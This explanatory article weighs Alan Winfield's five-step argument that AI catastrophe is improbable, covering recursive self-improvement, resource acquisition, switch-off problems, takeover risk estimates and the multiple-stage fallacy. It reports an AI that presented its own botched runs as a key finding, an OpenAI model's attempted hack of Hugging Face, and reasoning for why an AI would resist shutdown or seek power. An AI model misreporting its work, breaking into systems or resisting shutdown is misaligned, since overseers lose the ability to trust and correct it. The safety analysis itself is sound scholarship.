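# Alan Winfield's chain of ifs: does AI catastrophe need too many unlikely steps?

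## What Winfield argued and why

In August 2014 the British roboticist Alan Winfield argued in the Guardian that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to bring catastrophe on humanity because so many things would have to happen first. He named five conditions, each building on the one before, and said we would have a problem only if all five came true. Arguments in which an outcome requires several conditions to all be met are called conjunctive arguments.

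Winfield's article came out during a public debate about the dangers of AI. In July 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that an AI far more capable than people would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had. Early in August Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and described AI as "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December, after Winfield's article had appeared, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The science writer Michael Shermer later quoted Musk, Hawking and Winfield's argument in his column *Apocalypse A.I* (2017).

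Winfield trained as an electronic engineer and co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He worked on robot swarms before he turned to robot ethics, the study of how to design and use robots responsibly. He was still working in the field in March 2026, when he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026). Winfield recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that until 2014 he thought no robot could choose its actions by ethical rules. Then he changed his mind and built one. It carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings, and it steered across the path of a second robot, which stood in for a person, to stop that robot from falling into a "hole" in the floor.

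### The chain

The argument depends on three ideas. Human-level AI, which Winfield calls "human equivalent AI", would match people across the whole range of mental tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly all mental tasks. An intelligence explosion would supposedly lead from the first to the second, as an AI as good as its designers at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one again. The worry that this self-improvement could end in a loss of control goes back to I. J. Good in 1966, according to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, a 2019 book chapter, Winfield describes the explosion as one of two parts of the "technological singularity". The other is the belief that from then on humanity's future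 becomes unpredictable and in some sense out of control.

Winfield's five conditions, in the 2014 wording that Shermer quotes, run as follows:

1. People succeed in building human-level AI.
2. That AI "acquires a full understanding of how it works".
3. It manages to improve itself, and the product is superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence, "accidentally or maliciously, starts to consume resources".
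5. People "fail to pull the plug".

If all of this happens, Winfield wrote, "we may well have a problem". He judged the risk improbable, though not impossible.

The fourth condition includes the word "accidentally", so it covers harm from a machine that isn't hostile. This is the case that worried Bostrom, whose standard example is an AI that makes paperclips. When it runs out of wire, it uses every atom within reach, including those in people, without any ill will. Critics therefore can't dismiss the chain by saying that Winfield was arguing only against hostile machines, and showing that machines have no reason to hate us isn't enough to defend it.

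Winfield gave no probabilities. "Improbable" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and when human survival is at stake, those odds would justify very different policies. He also gave no date. A chain of events that is unlikely to be complete by 2050 could still be likely to be complete by 2200, and most of his reasons for doubting the first condition concern timing.

### Why he doubted human-level AI

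Winfield had set out those reasons five months earlier. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and then a director of engineering at Google, had given the Observer an interview that led to headlines about robots outsmarting their makers by 2029. Winfield replied in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014) that Kurzweil was "profoundly wrong".

Winfield first complained that nobody had explained what "as smart as humans" means. He argued that intelligence comes in several kinds rather than being a single quantity. People have the analytical intelligence that IQ tests reward, emotional intelligence, which matters a good deal for making decisions, and social intelligence, which lets them guess what others believe and intend. A machine could advance quickly in analytical intelligence yet have little of the other two.

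He also held that human intelligence depends on having a body. Following the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, he thought it a mistake to treat the mind as software that could run on any hardware. Engineers would have to design body and mind together, and Winfield thought no existing engineering method could do it. Growing up was a further difficulty. Kurzweil presumably meant a well-educated adult and not a baby, and researchers had barely begun to understand the years of development and nurture that turn one into the other. Winfield added that even if somebody had already built a robot with the potential for human intelligence, fifteen years might be too short for it to mature.

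Winfield next turned to computing power. Kurzweil's optimism relied on Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to get more powerful. Winfield compared this to building a cathedral, which takes a great deal of marble but also a design and the skill to carry it out. The last item on his list was learning. People can learn something in one setting, generalise it and apply it to a quite different problem, and he called this ability fundamental and still out of reach for AI. He conceded that the machine would not need to be conscious. He wrote this more than eight years before the release of ChatGPT, and his point about general learning has held up worst.

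The cathedral comparison has a gap, and Winfield knew of it. Natural evolution produced human intelligence without a design, so perhaps engineers could let an artificial evolution do the same inside a computer and never need to understand the result. In July 2014, in Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?*, he tried to close the gap with an estimate of the electricity bill. The 2019 chapter gives the working. The total energy is

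$$E = g \cdot p \cdot e$$

where $e$ is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature, $p$ the size of the population and $g$ the number of generations. Winfield began with a simulated robot whose artificial nervous system was about the size of a nematode worm's, 302 neurons, which costs about 9 joules an hour to run. Scaling up to a human brain with its 85 billion neurons, and allowing for longer tests, he put $e$ at around 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is $10^{18}$ joules). He then multiplied by a million to cover populations, generations, other species evolving alongside and failed runs, a factor he considered very optimistic. That makes 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 in 2010, so the project would swallow the world's whole energy output for roughly 200 years.

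This figure is rough, as Winfield acknowledges. He admits that his assumption about brain size is almost certainly unsafe, and the factor of a million is a guess. More importantly, the estimate counts only against evolving an intelligence. Winfield lists two other approaches, designing an intelligence and reverse-engineering the human one, and the case against those rests on the earlier claim that nobody knows how to do either.

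He pressed that claim harder as time went on. In a euRobotics press notice in September 2017, he said that robots smarter than humans could be hundreds of years away, and that making human-level AI was probably about as difficult as building a faster-than-light warp drive. In the 2019 chapter he went a little further, saying that AI might have even further to go, because physicists have candidate designs for a warp drive that are consistent with general relativity, but there is no theory of general intelligence. By then he had also extended his doubt about 2029 to 2039 and 2049. The comparison seems too strong. Nobody has ever seen a warp drive, but human brains show that general intelligence is possible and can run on very little power. And evolution, as Winfield had already allowed, produced it without a theory.

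### The other four conditions

Winfield discusses the second and third conditions briefly. On the second, he argues that an AI as capable as most people could not redesign itself, because most people could not design an AI. It would need to know everything its designer knew, or more likely everything a whole team of designers knew, and then have some insight that the team had missed. He calls this very unlikely. On the third, he sees no sound basis for thinking that even an AI as smart as a very smart cognitive scientist could easily improve itself. He thinks it more logical to suppose that each gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last, which would slow an intelligence explosion. He offers no measurements to support this supposition about how research works.

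Winfield says that each of the ifs needs detailed consideration, but he considers only the first three in detail. The fourth and fifth are whether a superintelligence would start to consume resources and whether people could switch it off. The closest he comes to giving a reason for doubting these is a remark in the 2017 notice from euRobotics. He accepted there that future robots might well be smarter and more autonomous than humans, but said they would still be "machines designed by humans, for humans", and so there was "no real risk" of their getting out of control. Here, unlike in the chain argument, he grants the early conditions and relies on human design to block the later ones. This argument is weak on its own, since people design plenty of things that behave in ways they did not intend, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine.

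Winfield stated his conclusion more strongly on some occasions than on others. In a British Academy debate, printed as Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he dismissed out-of-control superintelligence as "a fantasy". That October, according to BBC News' *Prof Winfield* (2017), he called a robot takeover "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said that artificial stupidity was the bigger danger. Two years later, in the chapter, he again called the outcome improbable but not impossible, and said people should be "a little worried". His argument supports the milder wording, because showing that five uncertain things must all happen can make an outcome unlikely, but doesn't make it a fantasy unless one of the five is impossible, and Winfield never says that any of them is.

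His view of where attention should go stays constant. He thinks people who dwell on superintelligence neglect climate change, inequality and bioterrorism, and commit the fallacy of "privileging the hypothesis", which means giving one possibility serious study before any evidence has singled it out. In the British Academy debate he asked for "rather dull" safety engineering of the kind used for washing machines and aircraft, backed by technical standards and regulation to enforce them.

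### Shermer's version

Shermer's 2017 column brought the chain to a wider public. Shermer put it first among his reasons for scepticism and stated what Winfield had left implicit, that the apocalypse would not happen if any step in the sequence failed. He then added three reasons of his own.

One was that there was time to build in checks at every stage because, Shermer wrote, AI had developed much more slowly than people had predicted. He quoted Google's Eric Schmidt, who asked whether humans would not notice what was happening and turn the computers off, and he mentioned work at the AI company DeepMind on an off switch, the "big red button". In effect, this argument adds detail to Winfield's fifth condition, and it depends on its premise about the pace of progress.

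The remaining two concern motives. Shermer borrowed from the psychologist Steven Pinker the charge that doomsayers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, as if intelligence came with a wish to dominate. He also argued that a computer that "wants" to turn the world into paperclips would have to have emotions and so, as the science writer Michael Chorost had put it, would also be open to punishment for behaving badly. Both points count against a malicious AI, but much less against an accidental catastrophe, which Winfield had included in his chain. The paperclip machine needs only a goal and the means to pursue it, not an urge to dominate, and it is not obvious why pursuing a goal would require emotions.

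An article published in the magazine Skeptic after March 2023 gave seven reasons to doubt that AI threatens human existence. It cited Winfield's chain to support the claim that people would have time to reprogram an AI that developed an unforeseen motive. None of Winfield's five conditions is about time, so the article cited him for something he had not argued.

### Winfield since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Winfield signed it. The letter asked, among other things, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", so his signature could look like a change of mind.

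His own account does not support that. In an interview that year, UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was right to speak out about the dangers of GPT-4 and similar systems. The dangers he then named were fake text, audio and video, their use by criminals and in elections, and the carbon emissions of very large models. He called for regulation and for watermarks on everything AI generates. He said he was not worried that these systems were becoming more intelligent than humans, because they had "no understanding whatsoever" of what they produced. That remark was about the language models of 2023, and he neither repeated nor withdrew his 2014 judgement about superintelligence.

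Winfield returned to that judgement in a June 2025 talk to the Swindon Science Cafe. He showed the Guardian article as a relic of the days when the singularity was "the main thing we worried about", then turned to the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants the United States and China to stop their companies from building human-level AI. He then asked whether AI itself is an existential threat and answered "No", adding that he feared human stupidity much more. This answer is less qualified than his 2014 one, and in the notes of the talk he gives no new argument for it before moving on to the energy and water that AI consumes and the badly paid people who label its data.

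## The five conditions one by one

The evidence on Winfield's conditions has changed a good deal since 2014. Regardless of the date, it also matters whether each condition is necessary for catastrophe. Every extra condition makes the chain less likely, so including an unnecessary one makes the danger look smaller than it is.

### Human-level AI

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company describes its work with mathematicians in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, its competitor Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the management scholar Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI".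 A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others.

Leading models still do some ordinary paid work poorly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them the regular tasks of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and graded the results by its standards for employees. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

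In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

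All of this is office work. Winfield also required emotional and social intelligence and a mind that had developed together with a body, which the Epoch tests barely measure. By his standard the first condition is still unmet, though machines have come much further in general learning than he expected.

Catastrophe may not need everything Winfield asked for. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument, that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but survive only because people allow it. A body may not be essential either. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptics' objections, points out that a program with internet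 access can hire people and pay them in digital currency. The next steps in Winfield's chain, in which the AI improves itself, require skill at AI research, which a machine could have without being good at comforting a friend.

### Full self-understanding

The second condition would make sense if people built AI the way they build engines, where an engineer has to know what the parts do before improving them. Modern AI doesn't work like that. A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Developers choose a measure of error, $L(\theta)$, and a computer then repeats a small correction many times over:

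$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The term $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step, so each correction moves the parameters slightly towards lower error. The computer can calculate this without anyone knowing what a particular parameter contributes. Developers also find better training data and network designs largely by experiment. They try a change and keep it if the score goes up.

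An AI could help with that work without fully understanding itself. It would need to suggest changes, write the code and interpret the results. Winfield's condition could therefore be replaced with a weaker one, that an AI can do useful AI research. His objection that an AI only as capable as most people could not redesign itself is much weaker when an AI's abilities are uneven. A model that proves a famous conjecture and botches a simple graphic doesn't have an average person's mix of abilities, and AI research depends mainly on the technical ones.

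Lack of self-understanding might still lead an AI with a goal to decide against building a more capable successor. Unless it understands how its goal arises from its parameters, it can't be sure the successor will share that goal. Human developers have the same problem with AI, but it wouldn't stop them from building the successor themselves.

Nobody fully understands today's models, so this condition is also unmet. But Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. If he is right, poor understanding makes catastrophe more likely, which is the opposite of its effect in Winfield's chain.

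### Self-improvement

AI already contributes to its own improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes a long passage from the same essay, in which Amodei describes a "broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and says that AI can't do it yet but may be able to in the near future.

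Some of the range in between has been measured. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Amodei wants the law to make AI companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. His own company, Anthropic, would have to comply, and it has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly short. He calculates that if six generations of models separated the start of full self-improvement from the point where people could no longer stop it, the waits would add 84 days in total. He says that six is an assumption and may be far too high. Still, this dispute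 is about how to slow a process that Winfield thought very unlikely to begin.

None of this shows that self-improvement would reach superintelligence. Winfield suspected that each gain in intelligence would be harder than the last, and the philosopher David Thorstad developed that suspicion into an argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the same rate of progress takes more and more effort. Keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, such as an experiment that takes a month to run however clever the researchers are.

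A toy calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each generation of AI does research $g$ times as fast as the one before, while the next improvement takes $c$ times as much work. Each generation then takes $c/g$ times as long to build as the previous one. If $g$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 2, a first generation that took twelve months is followed by one that takes sixteen and another that takes about twenty-one, and there is no explosion. If $c$ is only 1.2, every generation takes 0.8 times as long as the last. The total time for any number of generations then stays below

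$$\frac{12}{1-0.8} = 60 \text{ months}$$

This is a small-scale version of the intelligence explosion. Returns diminish in both cases, since $c$ is above 1, so the outcome depends on whether the work gets harder faster than the workers get better. METR's result is evidence that AI speeds up research now, but it doesn't show how much harder the next step will be. Real progress also depends on chips and electricity, which the calculation leaves out. No such process could go on for ever, but Yampolskiy notes that physical and computational limits offer no protection if they lie well above human ability.

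Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence. People could develop superintelligence slowly, with AI as one of their tools, and catastrophe wouldn't depend on whether people or AI had done most of the work. A slow arrival would mainly affect the last condition, by giving people more time to react.

### Consuming resources

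Winfield's fourth condition sounds like a further piece of bad luck, but there is a general argument that many different goals lead to it. A chess program can search more moves with more computers, and a paperclip machine can make more paperclips with more metal. Let $A$ be the plans open to a system now, and $B$ the plans open to it once it has more money, energy or computing power. If $B$ includes everything in $A$, then

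$$\max_{b \in B} U(b) \geq \max_{a \in A} U(a)$$

where $U$ measures how well a plan serves the system's goal. This holds whatever the goal is. Philosophers call the general idea instrumental convergence: systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The inequality ignores what it costs to get the resources, however, and a system that can already reach a modest goal in full gains nothing from having more. So the argument gives many systems a reason to acquire resources, which other considerations could outweigh.

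Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought that ordinary engineering would solve this problem. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun says that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot so effective at pursuing its goal, and extremely careless to leave out obvious safeguards. Russell answers that such drives appear as subgoals whether or not anybody builds them in. That doesn't quite answer the point about safeguards, for which Russell relies on a different claim, that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly.

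Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raised a more philosophical objection. They reduced the standard argument for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the word means the same thing in both.

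Müller and Cannon consider each meaning of intelligence in turn. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so an AI with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too, and it is no longer obvious that it would keep whatever goal it started with. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the first premise becomes doubtful instead. A chess program processes only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back and recognize that power supplies and human opponents also affect its results. If it can do that, it is unclear why it couldn't also question whether chess is worth playing. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can work out that killing everyone would help it win, but can never think that some things matter more than Go. That limit seems arbitrary to them.

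Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His AI can reflect freely on its goal, but it needs some standard to judge the goal by, and the standard it has is the goal itself. A paperclip machine that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems will judge the switch by which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its current goal. He allows for odd exceptions. For example, if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ of them if it does, the machine will switch because that leads to more paperclips.

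Häggström says the Go program can consider the thoughts it supposedly can't have, and will reject them. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the program, then it will judge that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

Häggström admits that this would fail if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it compelled the agent to act on it. He is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his defence is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

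Häggström makes the stronger argument. Müller and Cannon show that a capable AI could question its goal, but Häggström explains why this need not lead it to a kinder one. The people in the examples who improve their goals by reflection already care about many things. Neither side settles whether the systems that companies train have a single fixed goal. Even if Müller and Cannon are right about superintelligence, a highly capable instrumental AI could, as they accept, cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

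### Pulling the plug

In Shermer's column, Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. Alan Turing had already considered cutting the power, without much faith in it, and Russell explains why it might not work. A system can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off. If it is capable enough to understand this, it has a reason to prevent it, even with no fear of death and no wish to live. Russell compares "just switch it off" to advising somebody to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting the stones on the right squares.

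The comparison works only if the machine is much more capable than the people at the switch. A superintelligence would be more capable by definition, so Russell's reply is strong if Winfield's third condition has already been met. The switch may work well against a weaker system. In his reply, Russell also assumes that the machine pursues a fixed objective, a design he wants AI researchers to abandon.

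Whether people can shut down an AI also depends on where it runs. Many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, must send requests to a large model on a company's computers. In a discussion of "rogue AI" that AIhub (2026) published in November, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called this a point of control, because the company can cut off access. He added that this would require every agent to have a secure identity, which agents currently lack. A program that doesn't depend on a remote model is harder to get rid of. Dietterich believes that old computer viruses still survive on hardware that nobody has retired, and he thinks AI systems could build things that persist in the same way. If a model's parameters had been copied to many machines in several countries, shutting down any one machine would not stop it.

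Schmidt also assumed that people who notice a problem will act on it. The AIhub discussion started from an OpenAI model's attempt to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Rina Dechter, another computer scientist, asked how thousands of such incidents could have happened and why nobody had stopped them after the first. She said a biology company would withdraw an unsafe product and revise it.

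One likely answer is that switching off an AI system does more damage the more businesses and public services rely on it, so its owner will want to be surer before doing it. Competition adds to this reluctance. The Straits Times takes Anthropic's choice of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

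There is also evidence that companies can hold back, at least when they own the system, can reach the controls and have few customers depending on it yet. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Turning off a system that already runs hospitals' software would be a harder decision, even if the system did nothing to prevent it.

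## How a chain of conditions becomes a probability

Winfield called catastrophe improbable without giving a probability for any of his five conditions. Anyone who wants to put a number on catastrophe has to estimate how likely each condition is and then combine the estimates, and both steps are easy to get wrong.

### The chain rule

Call the conditions $C_1$ to $C_5$. The probability that all five come true is

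$$P(C_1) \times P(C_2 \mid C_1) \times P(C_3 \mid C_1, C_2) \times P(C_4 \mid C_1, C_2, C_3) \times P(C_5 \mid C_1, \dots, C_4)$$

The upright bar means "given". The second factor, for example, is the conditional probability that an AI comes to understand itself fully, given that people have built human-level AI. The formula is called the chain rule, and it holds for any events.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that all five factors are equal. If each is 0.3, the result is 0.24%. At 0.5 it is 3.1%, at 0.8 it is 33%, and at 0.9 it is 59%, which makes catastrophe more likely than not. So an outcome that depends on five conditions isn't necessarily improbable. A final probability of one in ten needs factors of about 0.63, while one in a million needs factors of about 0.06. The result also depends on the number of conditions. If catastrophe doesn't require full self-understanding, dropping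 that condition raises the probability from 3.1% to 6.3% when each factor is 0.5.

A common mistake is to multiply the overall probabilities of the conditions as if they were independent. Suppose human-level AI has a probability of 0.5, and self-improvement, which can't happen without it, has an overall probability of 0.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.15, which counts the doubt about human-level AI twice, because the 0.3 already includes it. The probability of getting both is 0.3. The chain rule gives the same answer, because the probability of self-improvement given human-level AI is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

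### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a probability for every step of an argument like this. It covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that people can no longer control permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

Unlike Winfield's steps, Carlsmith's require neither full self-understanding nor an intelligence explosion. They concern what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans to pursue objectives, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. By an existential catastrophe, he means one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, whether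 or not anyone dies.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
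| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the final probability most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought that training might remove most of a system's tendency to seek power, and that tests would expose many of the systems that still had it. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control. He thought people might respond effectively after a disaster of that size, but he was far from certain.

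Carlsmith was not very confident in the 5% figure. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Progress in AI since 2021 has also made his first premise look much more likely than the 65% he gave it. If the first two premises were certain and the other four kept their original values, the product would be 9.9%.

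### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he suspected that the form of the argument had produced the number. People who want to appear reasonably uncertain about a step tend to choose a probability near one half, so the product of $n$ steps tends towards $1/2^n$, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the results for six steps (1.6%) and three steps (12.5%).

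Carlsmith had added a version with only three premises, which offers a partial check on this. It also came out at about 5%. If the number of steps had been lowering the result, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But the check isn't independent, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. Soares got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six. The gap was in the direction he had warned about, and he took it as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the problem.

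Soares was applying an idea from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they split an outcome into many stages, give each a probability, and multiply these to get a number that is too low. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March, according to the reference article *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the six and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25% for the last two stages.

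Trump's win doesn't prove 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's complaint was about the last two stages. The market comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because by March the traders knew how comfortably Trump had won the early contests, not just that he had won them. Even so, 25% looks low for a candidate who has already survived four stages that were meant to stop him.

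The fallacy has three parts. One is the failure to update on the earlier stages. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the later stages with his original view of Trump in mind, instead of the view he would hold after watching Trump succeed. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. Three things must go wrong, and each has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Before anyone knows which world this is, each failure has a probability of 50%, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

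$$0.5 \times 0.2^3 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3 = 0.26$$

If the first failure happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. After two failures, the chance of the third is 76%.

Carlsmith accepted that such links exist but doubted that they connect all of his premises. For instance, how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives. But he said he was considering changing his fifth premise, because in worlds where AI can do a trillion dollars of damage, it may often be able to take over completely. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double his total.

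Another part of the fallacy is reluctance to give any stage a probability near 1. The market's 75% for Trump corresponds to something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. Figures like these can sound overconfident, especially to people who have read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 70% for a stage will put any six-stage outcome below 12%, even one that is nearly certain.

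The last part is leaving out other ways to reach the same result. Carlsmith agreed that his product was a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that didn't fit all his premises.

Yudkowsky went too far when he advised against the whole method, calling it "a doomed methodology". The chain rule is correct, so the errors must come from the estimates or from the list of conditions, and some outcomes really do need many things to happen. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that somebody will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also warned that condensing an argument into fewer steps can hide how much it requires.

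Judging an outcome as a whole also has a known bias, in the opposite direction. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if seven marbles in a row were red, drawn with replacement from a bag that was 90% red, a chance of $0.9^7$, or 48%. Most people preferred the second bet. They seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little for the seven draws. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who take the danger from AI seriously, also warned in 2012 against predictions that consist of many-step stories.

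These findings don't contradict Yudkowsky. People tend to overestimate the probability of a long story when they judge it by how plausible it feels, and to underestimate it when they break the story into steps and give each one a cautious, middling number. Forecasting AI is also harder than the marble experiment, where everybody knew the probability of each draw and the draws didn't affect one another.

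Soares proposed a different check, describing survival as a chain too. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he offered only as an illustration, survival has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. That objection is fair, and it also applies to Winfield's chain, since catastrophe might not need all five of his conditions.

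### The dispute over 2.6%

The same argument came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. (Misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want.) Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply.

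The blogger listed five things that could prevent disaster and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
2. Ordinary training, in which people's ratings shape the AI's behaviour, makes it safe enough: 70%.
3. Better methods solve the problem: 70%.
4. The AI does something alarming first, and people shut it down: 60%.
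5. The AI isn't able to defeat humanity: 20%.

Disaster needs all five to fail, so its probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.026$$

The arithmetic is right, and the blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. He answered that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Harms replied that saying so isn't the same as doing it. The blogger's reasons for optimism at the third stage included directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. But by that stage, the calculation already assumes that such training has failed.

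Harms suggested merging the second and third stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This doesn't change the final probability, because a 70% chance of success, followed by another 70% chance if the first fails, comes to 91%. The merger is useful because someone who would say 70% twice might hesitate to say that researchers have a 91% chance of making superintelligence safe. If they gave the combined stage 70% instead, the final probability would be 8.6%.

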